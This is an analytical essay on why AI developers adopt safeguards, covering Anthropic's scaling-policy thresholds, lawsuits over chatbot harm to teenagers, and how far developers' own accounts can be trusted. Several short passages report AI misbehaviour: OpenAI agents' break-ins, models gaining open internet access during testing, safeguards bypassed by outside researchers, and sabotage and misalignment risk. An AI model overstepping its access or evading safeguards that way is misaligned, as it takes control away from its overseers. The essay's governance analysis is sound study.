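Version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the launch, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic treated the new model as past the threshold for known weapons, which calls for the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In that case Anthropic plans to extend its protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases".

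The broad biology block looks very much like that expanded protection, but Anthropic's policy didn't require it because the company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's separate framework for legal purposes uses the same threshold, so California's SB 53 doesn't seem to have required the block either.

However, Anthropic had raised the threshold on May 26, two weeks before the launch. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) compares the two versions. The old one covered a model that could help threat actors obtain and use such weapons, whether or not it could replace a specialist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), called the new threshold strictly harder to cross and criticised Anthropic for calling the change a clarification in a system card.

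Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, the new model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This finding closely resembles the old threshold, and the model would probably have crossed that threshold as it stood in early May. Anthropic relaxed its rule, then two weeks later did much of what the old rule would have required for a model that crossed the threshold.

The direction of these two changes is evidence against the policy being the immediate cause. If the rule had been the only reason for the block, a weaker rule should have led to a weaker safeguard. The policy may still have had an indirect effect if staff planned the wider protections while the old threshold applied and then went ahead with them.

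Fear of the harm is a better-supported explanation. In one exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an engineered disease. Graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist, but this ranking proves little, since generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic also had reports from weapons specialists, several of whom said the model had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant.

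Anthropic relaxed the threshold but added the protections anyway. It may have thought that the new wording described the danger better. For models past the threshold, the policy also recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves, and the new wording spared Anthropic from having to admit that it fell short. Anthropic doesn't bind itself to such recommendations, a distinction that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains. In the system card, Anthropic conceded that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model.

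In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects this sort of behaviour from frontier developers generally. He predicts that they will act on an obvious danger even if a model is technically below the threshold, and will find a way around the threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's handling of Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, is consistent with the first prediction. Anthropic again placed the model below the threshold for novel weapons, with some uncertainty, and kept the biology safeguards.

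### Lawsuits over harm to teenagers

Biological safeguards are a poor test of whether fear of lawsuits motivates AI developers, because nobody is known to have sued one over a biological attack. After families sued over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, OpenAI changed its products, as did Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
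| October 22, 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son; the company announces new protections for minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Two more families sue in Texas; Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers; the Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| May 21, 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks and work on recognising distress |
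| August 26, 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine sue OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam; OpenAI says parental controls are coming |
| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies, including both |
| September 16, 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the US Senate |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
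| October 28, 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |

OpenAI launched its parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. The controls also match the complaint, since they let parents link their account to a teenager's and can alert them to signs of acute distress. But OpenAI had begun working on users' distress before the lawsuit, and the FTC and the Senate both stepped in before the launch. The lawsuit could have caused the announcement in August, but it's much harder to say how much the lawsuit, rather than the FTC and the Senate, determined what OpenAI released a month later.

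Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats is even harder to attribute to one cause. It came a year and a week after Garcia sued, five months after the judge's ruling, and one day after the Senate bill. The company couldn't have planned such a change in a day, but it may have known what the senators were preparing. SB 243 can't fully explain the ban, because the law requires reminders and protections for minors but allows them to keep chatting. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. These were partly about the lawsuits, so the company's explanation doesn't isolate one cause, even if it is sincere.

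### Liability can push both ways

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-ins by its AI agents. OpenAI had already paused some training and tightened its controls that summer, so the lawsuit itself did not cause those changes, although the company may well have expected one by then.

The state's allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies gives other developers more reason to keep the promises they have made, but also more reason to make fewer promises or word them vaguely. A developer might even avoid a test whose result would look bad in court.

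Two months earlier, on September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

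The subscribers' claim is about an agreement between competitors, so it poses little threat to a company that adds a classifier on its own. It could discourage companies from delaying models together. It also gives each company a reason to describe any delay as its own decision and not mention competitors, which would make it harder to detect whether companies were matching each other's delays.

### When motives reinforce one another

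Research on factories suggests that legal and social pressures are often too intertwined to treat as competing explanations. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), they found that tighter regulation and political pressure had greatly reduced pollution over three decades and made the mills more alike. Most mills also went beyond their legal duties in several ways. Managers' attitudes and pressure from local communities and activists better explained the remaining differences between mills, which regulation did not account for.

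Their *Social License and Environmental Protection* (2004) uses the term "social license" for the demands of those communities and activists, which a company has to meet to keep the public's tolerance, whether or not they are law. Social pressure also becomes legal and economic pressure. For example, neighbours who dislike a mill's smell can complain to regulators, who may then tighten its permit, and the mill can lose customers through bad publicity. Laws that force companies to publish information give critics more information to use.

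Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that AI safety frameworks don't need ironclad commitments, only something like the feeling that "it would be embarrassing to fall short". If he is right, concern for reputation gives a company's own policy its force. Evidence that Anthropic feared embarrassment would then support the claim that its policy mattered.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead an analyst. Suppose a company will use a safeguard only if it faces more than 7 units of pressure, and a law, the threat of lawsuits and public opinion each exert 4. The total is 12, so the company adds the safeguard. Subtracting the law's 4 units still leaves 8, so the law appears to make no difference. But suppose plaintiffs depend on documents that the law makes companies publish, and the pressure from lawsuits would fall to 2 without them. Repealing the law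 would then leave only 6 units, and the company would drop the safeguard.

### How can researchers still separate them?

Character.AI and OpenAI faced the same public concern about teenagers and chatbots but were sued ten months apart, and each announced protections for young users on the day it was sued. If that concern had been enough, OpenAI should have acted soon after Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024. This is moderate evidence that being sued matters. It would be stronger if the products were more alike, but at the time people used Character.AI for companionship much more than they used ChatGPT for it. The FTC's inquiry is less useful for this kind of comparison because it reached seven companies on the same day.

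Researchers can also compare dangers within one company. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for biology but none for emotional harm to teenagers. Its biology safeguards were running when ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, before any known attack, while its parental controls came after a death and a lawsuit. Liability and reputation alone would have favoured protecting teenagers first, because they were already using the product in large numbers. The framework may therefore have led OpenAI to act on biology before any harm occurred. This comparison's main weakness is that a biological attack could kill far more people, which is a reason to act early even without a framework.

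Safeguards the public can't see help distinguish conviction from concern for reputation. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers had run without biology classifiers for almost a year because a label marked it as internal, according to Mowshowitz. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. One mistake is weak evidence about motives, but a pattern of strong public safeguards and neglected private ones would suggest that reputation was the motive. Anthropic's decision to publish the mistake is some evidence against that explanation.

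The best evidence comes when a requirement and another motive change in opposite directions, as when Anthropic relaxed its biology threshold and then blocked more biology-related use. The antitrust exemption that Amodei requested could provide another such case. If the government grants it, companies that wanted to slow down but feared antitrust law should begin to arrange joint delays. If none do, that fear was probably not what had stopped them.

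## How far can developers' own accounts be trusted?

Much of the evidence about why developers add safeguards or hold models back comes from the developers themselves. A typical system card contains claims about what the company did, what it measured, and why it made its decision, and the reasons are the hardest to check.

Outsiders can often test whether a safeguard exists. When xAI released Grok 4, an outsider found within two days that it had almost no protection against dangerous requests. But outsiders can test only the versions they can access. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was using real-time classifiers to block dangerous uses of its new model. The classifiers did apply to the public, but the company disclosed in August 2026 that they had not applied to the contractors who rate the models' answers.

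Developers can be wrong about their safeguards even when they are sincere, and Anthropic seems not to have known about this gap when it made the claim. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the label that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so the conversations never reached reviewers. Anthropic later had another model search all of them, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Mowshowitz points out that, until events at OpenAI prompted a review, Anthropic had also failed to notice that models had open internet access on 141,006 occasions during testing.

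Measurements depend on how hard the testers try and how they interpret the results. After its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. By 2026 its models were scoring near the top of many tests, which made the tests less useful. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026).

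METR thought this survey provided little evidence. In its original review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only 16 people surveyed, one answer shifts the result by about 6 percentage points. METR could find this error because someone outside the company can recount survey answers. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on later evidence, including its own tests.

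### Why are reasons so hard to check?

People are often wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their behaviour often don't observe its cause and instead give a plausible reason, which is often the same one a stranger would guess.

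An employee who knows that a company has a biology threshold may likewise sincerely cite it as the reason for a decision, even if the real cause was a competitor's launch or a worried executive. Other psychologists, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, objected that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking about during a task, but are much less accurate when asked later why they acted. If so, messages from the week of a decision are better evidence than a blog post explaining it months later.

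A company's reasons are even harder to establish, because several people take part in the decision and others write the public account. For example, Anthropic's chief executive could want a classifier because he fears biological weapons, while its Responsible Scaling Officer could want it because the policy requires it. The company may therefore have no single reason that it could report.

Political scientists face the same problem when they interview ministers and officials. Oisín Tansey argued in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (2007) that researchers tracing a decision should seek out its most important participants instead of a random sample, because these people know things the documents don't record. But he warned that participants may exaggerate or play down their roles, and that memories fade. An interviewer could learn more by asking an Anthropic executive which alternatives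 staff drafted, who objected and when than by asking why the company added a classifier. Other participants can confirm or contradict what the executive says about drafts, objections and dates.

### What does a developer gain from its account?

A company that declares that its model has crossed a threshold may have to pay for expensive safeguards or delay the model. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it couldn't protect a more dangerous model in time. As GovAI explains, this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached the next threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

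If this incentive matters, developers should admit to crossing thresholds more readily when doing so places little burden on them. Anthropic's thresholds for automated research may be an example. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, though it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

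Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and added one for models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work. For those models, Anthropic mainly has to report on their abilities and how it monitors them. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an essay by a critic of the company, quotes Anthropic as calling the new threshold similar in spirit to the old one and saying that several past models would meet it. So the company acknowledged that its models had crossed a threshold once the main consequence was a reporting requirement. This is only suggestive, because Anthropic had also changed the definition, and it had already volunteered a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

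Some critics drew a harsher conclusion from the rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz endorses the argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, although gracefully, since the company noticed. Karnofsky's admission also helped his case for dropping the implied promise to pause, but it is still believable because he had little need to describe his own discomfort to make that case.

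Developers have reasons to misreport why they adopted safeguards, as well as what their models can do. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become a model for regulation, and found that policymakers cared a lot about whether a practice was feasible without slowing the industry. A company that wants such regulation has reason to say that its framework produced good safeguards without undue burden, while one that fears new duties has reason to present the same safeguards as a free choice, so that they don't become a standard it must meet next time.

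### Was the Mythos Preview risk discussion late?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of a model's risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24 and published its discussion on April 7, the day it announced the model.

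The critic argues in the essay that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic cited that rule in the system card to explain why it was publishing a discussion even though only selected organisations would get Mythos Preview. But some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving it to selected organisations in April was a public deployment, giving it to the partners in March seems to have been one too.

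One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use a model, which they couldn't in March or April. On that reading, Anthropic published a discussion that wasn't required, and the sentence in the system card may be left over from an earlier plan for a general release. Other readers objected that Anthropic shouldn't benefit from its own ambiguous wording. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the allegation.

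The critic considers the 30-day rule less clear. The discussion came 42 days after internal use began, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the model poses the extra risk. Anthropic met the deadline if it made that determination on March 8 or later. The policy didn't say how soon after deployment the company had to decide. Anthropic also judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it isn't clear whether that increase is "significant".

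Anthropic revised these rules in May, but the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still doesn't define "publicly deploy" in the section on timing, and the 30 days still run from the company's own determination. The policy also calls for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. A published finding on Mythos Preview would be much better evidence than the current argument over wording. The allegation concerns a document that may have been a few weeks late, and doesn't suggest that Anthropic lied about the model.

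### Late and missing system cards

Other developers have published their safety documents late, or not at all.

| Model | Release in 2025 | System card or model card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 |

Google described the March version of Gemini as experimental. OpenAI published the card for deep research, a tool that writes reports from web searches, on the day it opened the tool to more subscribers. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it was not a frontier model. As with Mythos Preview, each of these explanations depends on what counts as a release or a frontier model, which the developer decides for itself. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant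 new public releases.

These delays make causes harder to trace. A card published at launch at least shows what the company was willing to say before it knew how the public would react. xAI published the Grok 4 card only after heavy criticism, so its explanation of the filters could have been a response to that criticism.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish an index of how much developers disclose. In the December 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, risks and a model's effects after release. Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

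*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average company score of 40. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the leading frontier developers were in the middle. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed some of the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, since the industry as a whole has little incentive to disclose.

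The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their disclosures are accurate. A company can earn a point for describing a safeguard that has stopped working, as Anthropic's had on its contractors' traffic. A low score is more informative for tracing decisions, because it means that outsiders have few statements to test. The scores date from before California's SB 53 took effect. If the law works, scores on risks and safeguards should rise in later editions, while scores on subjects the law leaves out should change little.

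### Admissions and early documents

A developer's statement deserves more trust if it goes against the developer's interests. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains several such statements. The company disclosed that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access without biology classifiers for about two weeks. It also raised its February report's assessment of overall risk at that time from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked the contractors.

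Anthropic published criticism from one of its own models. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, and asked whether a draft of the report misrepresented what the company knew. Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely. It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the risk level. Although Claude is hardly an independent auditor of Anthropic, it had access to messages that no outside critic had seen.

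Admissions can also improve a company's reputation for honesty, and a company can admit small faults while hiding large ones. Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic improved somewhat, but only on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst. It helps to ask which of a company's interests a statement harms. For instance, Anthropic's denial that its policy led it to restrict Mythos Preview weakened its case for the policy but may have helped it avoid setting a precedent.

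Documents from before a decision are useful because nobody could have written them to justify the outcome. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for real-time classifiers is good evidence that the idea didn't originate with the test results for Claude Opus 4. It is weaker evidence that the company's policy was the reason for the classifiers, since Anthropic published the plan as part of promoting the policy. Researchers should also save dated copies, because developers can revise documents after publishing them. Anthropic reworded part of its risk assessment of Mythos Preview after readers took it to mean that the company saw a way to fix all future alignment failures. It had meant only the failures it had found in that model.

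### Statements with legal penalties

The threat of punishment makes developers less likely to lie outright. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith, so it does little to prevent honest mistakes or a flattering choice of reasons.

Securities law, which governs the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing, is stricter in that a US company selling new shares is liable to investors for important false statements in its registration documents, even if it made them innocently. But the law covers only what would matter to an investor, and the reason for a biology classifier may not. Companies also protect themselves by listing everything that could go wrong, so a general warning that safety commitments might delay products is almost no evidence that they ever did. A figure for the revenue Anthropic lost by delaying a particular model would be much better evidence,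 because the company could face lawsuits for getting it wrong, but it still wouldn't establish why the model was delayed.

Court cases can produce documents that a company never chose to publish, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. The best-known example is Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about his memo questioning Sam Altman's honesty. The testimony is a reason for some caution about statements that rest on Altman's word alone, but it concerns events before the board briefly removed him in 2023. The suit is about whether OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission, so lawyers had little reason to ask why staff put a biology monitor on ChatGPT agent in 2025.

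California's case against OpenAI could produce better evidence than either side's public account. For now, the complaint contains one side's allegations, but if the case continues, the state can demand internal messages about how staff understood the company's policies.

### Confirmation from outside

Government testers can confirm what safeguards do. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that American and British testers had examined several versions of its classifiers, some before Claude Opus 4 came out. The testers had access to unprotected models and live classifier scores, so they could mount stronger attacks than most outsiders could. They found a range of weaknesses before and after the launch, and one attack led Anthropic to restructure its defences.

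This is good evidence that the classifiers existed before the launch and were imperfect. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic repaired them, because only the company says so. Reports that the testers publish themselves don't rely on the company's account. Neither kind of report establishes why a developer wanted the safeguard, since testers examine the model and don't see how executives made the decision.

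Outside reviewers with access to unpublished material can check whether a public document summarizes it fairly. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented the evidence clearly. Together with METR's criticism of the staff survey, this suggests that Anthropic can report evidence honestly and still draw stronger conclusions than it supports. In April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review, but it didn't use that power for the August report.

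Whistleblowers are among the few people who could reveal how a decision was made. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, the Florida radio station WDBO reported. He gave up his job over this, so he was probably sincere. But his complaint, as reported, was general, and a complaint helps to trace a decision only if it identifies a model, a date and what managers did. Anthropic's employees can also report breaches of its policy anonymously inside the company. The board receives updates every quarter, but Anthropic doesn't promise to publish even serious cases that it confirms.

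### Three statements graded

The likelihoods below are invented, like those in the earlier examples. Each row starts from even odds on the claim in the second column.

| Anthropic's statement | Claim | Chance of the statement if the claim is true | If it is false | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic (August 2026) | The gap existed | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
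| Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Fable 5 resists universal jailbreaks | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| The policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards" (February 2026) | The policy made the classifiers stronger | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first statement is almost completely credible because hardly any company would invent such a gap. Many companies would have kept quiet about a real one, which is why the chance of a company making the statement is only 0.30 even if the gap was real.

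The June statement deserves moderate trust. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch. Those testers could have publicly contradicted the company. But skilled testers can miss flaws, and a universal jailbreak is only the most serious kind of bypass. Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch.

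The February statement is weak evidence, because Anthropic would probably have praised its policy whether or not it made the difference. Karnofsky's account is somewhat stronger evidence because it is more specific. He wrote that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. He also wrote that running them took help from many teams with other priorities, who had to build them into products, handle customers' complaints and decide on exemptions. He admitted that he was unsure whether the effort had been worthwhile.

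But Karnofsky advises Anthropic on the policy, so his account is not independent of the company's. If his account adds another likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the policy's favour, belief rises from 0.60 to 0.69. A dated message in which a manager asked to launch without the classifiers, and a colleague refused because of the policy, would then raise it to about 0.96, using the earlier likelihood ratio of 10 for such a memo.

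## How does complying before a law applies affect what can be credited to it?

Anticipatory compliance means doing what a law will or may require before it applies. For example, xAI replaced its safety framework on December 31, 2025, the day before California's SB 53 came into force. A researcher who counts only changes made once a law is in force misses cases like this and underestimates the law's effect. But a safeguard that predates a law may also have been adopted for unrelated reasons, or may have helped bring the law about.

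Developers can have at least four reasons for acting early:

- *Preparing for an enacted law.* A developer that sets up incident reporting in 2026 to meet New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is preparing.
- *Softening or preventing a bill.* Lawmakers may see less need for a strict law if companies already have safeguards.
- *Shaping a bill.* A developer may publish its own practice in the hope that lawmakers will copy it.
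- *Following a foreign law everywhere.* A developer that has to assess its models for the European Union may do the same for customers elsewhere, because one process is cheaper than two.

A developer's reason for complying early affects how long a safeguard is likely to last. A developer preparing for a law will probably keep the safeguard while the law is in force. One that only wanted to prevent the law from passing has less reason to keep the safeguard once lawmakers lose interest.

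### How restraint can prevent a law

Companies can keep competitors out of a market by investing until entry is no longer profitable. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) applies this idea from economics to politics, treating consumers who want a law as the possible entrants. Organising a campaign takes time and money. If companies have already cut their pollution, a law would improve matters less, and the campaign may not be worth the time and money. Companies normally deter competitors by making entry less rewarding, but in this model they deter consumers by making them better off, even if the consumers campaign anyway.

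Suppose campaigners value the safeguards in a strict AI law at 100 units, and a campaign that is certain to succeed would take resources worth 30. They would gain 70, so they campaign. If developers voluntarily supply safeguards worth 75, the law would add only 25, less than the 30 needed to win it, so the campaigners do nothing. They end up with 75 instead of 70, though the safeguards are weaker than the law would have required. A study of enacted laws would leave out these safeguards, because the threat of a law produced them and the law never passed.

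A developer gains from acting early if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where c is the cost of the early safeguard, p₀ is the chance of a law without it, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is what the law would cost the developer. Say the law would cost $200 million, and a $40 million safeguard would cut its chance from 60% to 30%. The safeguard saves an expected 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million, so it pays. If the political mood changes and the safeguard would only cut the chance from 20% to 10%, it saves $20 million and no longer pays. The developer drops it although the model is as dangerous as before. The formula leaves out one advantage of acting early, which is that a developer has less left to build if the law passes anyway.

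Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by the growth in membership of conservation groups. This measure is imperfect because conservationists are also customers and neighbours, who can put pressure on a company without any law. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied voluntary pollution cuts, list other motives, including fewer inspections and protection from lawsuits and boycotts. A company may also hope that its restraint will lead to stricter standards, if those would cost its competitors more.

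### What a before-and-after comparison misses

The table below shows a hypothetical law that companies start to expect in 2025 and that takes effect in 2026. No one could observe the last column in practice.

| Year | Releases with the safeguard | Releases with it if no law had been in prospect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, no law expected | 40% | 40% |
| 2025, law expected | 70% | 50% |
| 2026, law in force | 80% | 55% |

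The law added 25 percentage points in 2026, and the prospect of it had already added 20 in 2025. Comparing those two years therefore credits the law with only 10 points. Comparing 2026 with 2024 gives 40 points, which is too many, because more capable models would have led developers to add some safeguards anyway.

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, measured this bias using the caps that many US states have placed on punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish outrageous conduct. The caps reduce what doctors risk when patients sue, and the number of doctors in the specialties most exposed to lawsuits started to rise well before states adopted them. Malani and Reif estimated that the caps increased the supply of doctors by 1.1% if this early rise was ignored. Treating it as anticipation raised the estimate to between 1.5% and 2.6%, and added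 an effect of 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before adoption.

An early rise doesn't prove that anyone was anticipating a law. States might have adopted the caps because of what was happening to doctors, or for some reason that also attracted doctors. Malani and Reif admit they have no test that cleanly separates these possibilities, but they give evidence for anticipation. Public anger over cases outside medicine, such as a $2.7 million award to a woman who spilled McDonald's coffee on herself, led to many of the caps. Doctors also had good reason to look ahead, since moving to another state is expensive, and they could follow the debate in the news. In the four years before Pennsylvania adopted its cap in January 1997, the state's two largest newspapers published 84 articles that mentioned tort reform.

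People who anticipate a law can also act against its purpose. Malani and Reif cite research on American landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could stop them from developing the land. An AI developer might likewise rush to release a model with few safeguards before a deadline. Safeguards would then look unusually weak in the months before the law, and a before-and-after comparison would overstate the law's effect.

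Their correction is hard to apply to SB 53. They could compare states that adopted caps with states that didn't, but SB 53 applied to every large developer at once. They could also argue that the caps had little to do with doctors, whereas California's legislature wrote SB 53 with the developers' existing frameworks in mind.

### Did the frameworks change when the laws arrived?

If the laws changed what developers promise, their frameworks should differ before and after the laws. The clearest differences are in paperwork and in commitments that go beyond what the laws require.

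| Element | Before | Did a law require it? | By mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | In Anthropic's policy since 2023 | SB 53 requires a framework that covers them | Still there |
| Harmful manipulation by AI | Not among the dangers OpenAI tracked in April 2025 | Only the EU's rules cover it | In OpenAI's compliance document |
| Outside review of a company's risk reports | Not in Anthropic's policy | Not SB 53, which only makes developers disclose whether they used outside assessors | Required by Anthropic's policy in some cases |
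| No training or release without adequate safeguards | In Anthropic's policy | No | Dropped |

Aesop Academy (2026) reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 29, 2026, showing how its practices correspond to SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover manipulation but the US state laws don't, so OpenAI probably included it because of the EU. The timing is also consistent with EU influence, since the framework came five months after SB 53 took effect but about nine weeks before the European Commission could start imposing fines. But because the framework matches existing practices to the law, it is poor evidence that any practice changed.

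Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 24, 2026, leaves legal requirements it doesn't cover to other documents. Anthropic also declined to use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in the policy. This separation makes safeguards easier to trace, because one that appears only in the voluntary policy is unlikely to be there for legal reasons.

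The thresholds, the core of the frameworks, hardly changed. Anthropic adopted them two years before California passed SB 53, so their adoption should not be treated as preparation for that law.

### The laws copied the companies

Anthropic set out in 2023 to influence future laws, hoping that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation. In February 2026 it wrote that these policies had helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months after Anthropic announced its own, so lawmakers could see that several companies found the approach workable. In 2025 Anthropic also published a proposal for a transparency law to inform the debate over the state bills.

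CSIS describes a "coevolution between governments and companies". Bills close to industry practice became law, and stricter ones mostly failed. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes that requirement. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final vote.

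But legislators did more than copy the companies. CSIS compared nine regimes and found that only Anthropic's proposal lacked security measures such as protection for model weights. SB 53 covers these measures. Illinois has also approved a law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

OpenAI also tried to influence SB 53. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to accept a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If California had agreed, OpenAI would have had one set of duties instead of two, and researchers would find it even harder to tell whether a safeguard came from California's law or the EU's Code.

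When a law copies common practice, the companies it copied from will look the same before and after it, and its immediate effect on them may be close to zero. Its effect should be easier to find at companies that were behind. xAI had only a draft framework when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, so its later improvements are a better place to look for the law's effect than Anthropic's thresholds, although public criticism of xAI at the time could also explain them.

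### Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that commitment with two lists. The first contains measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. The second is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but won't promise to follow it alone.

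Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protection is as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless competitors, which may be the most likely situation.

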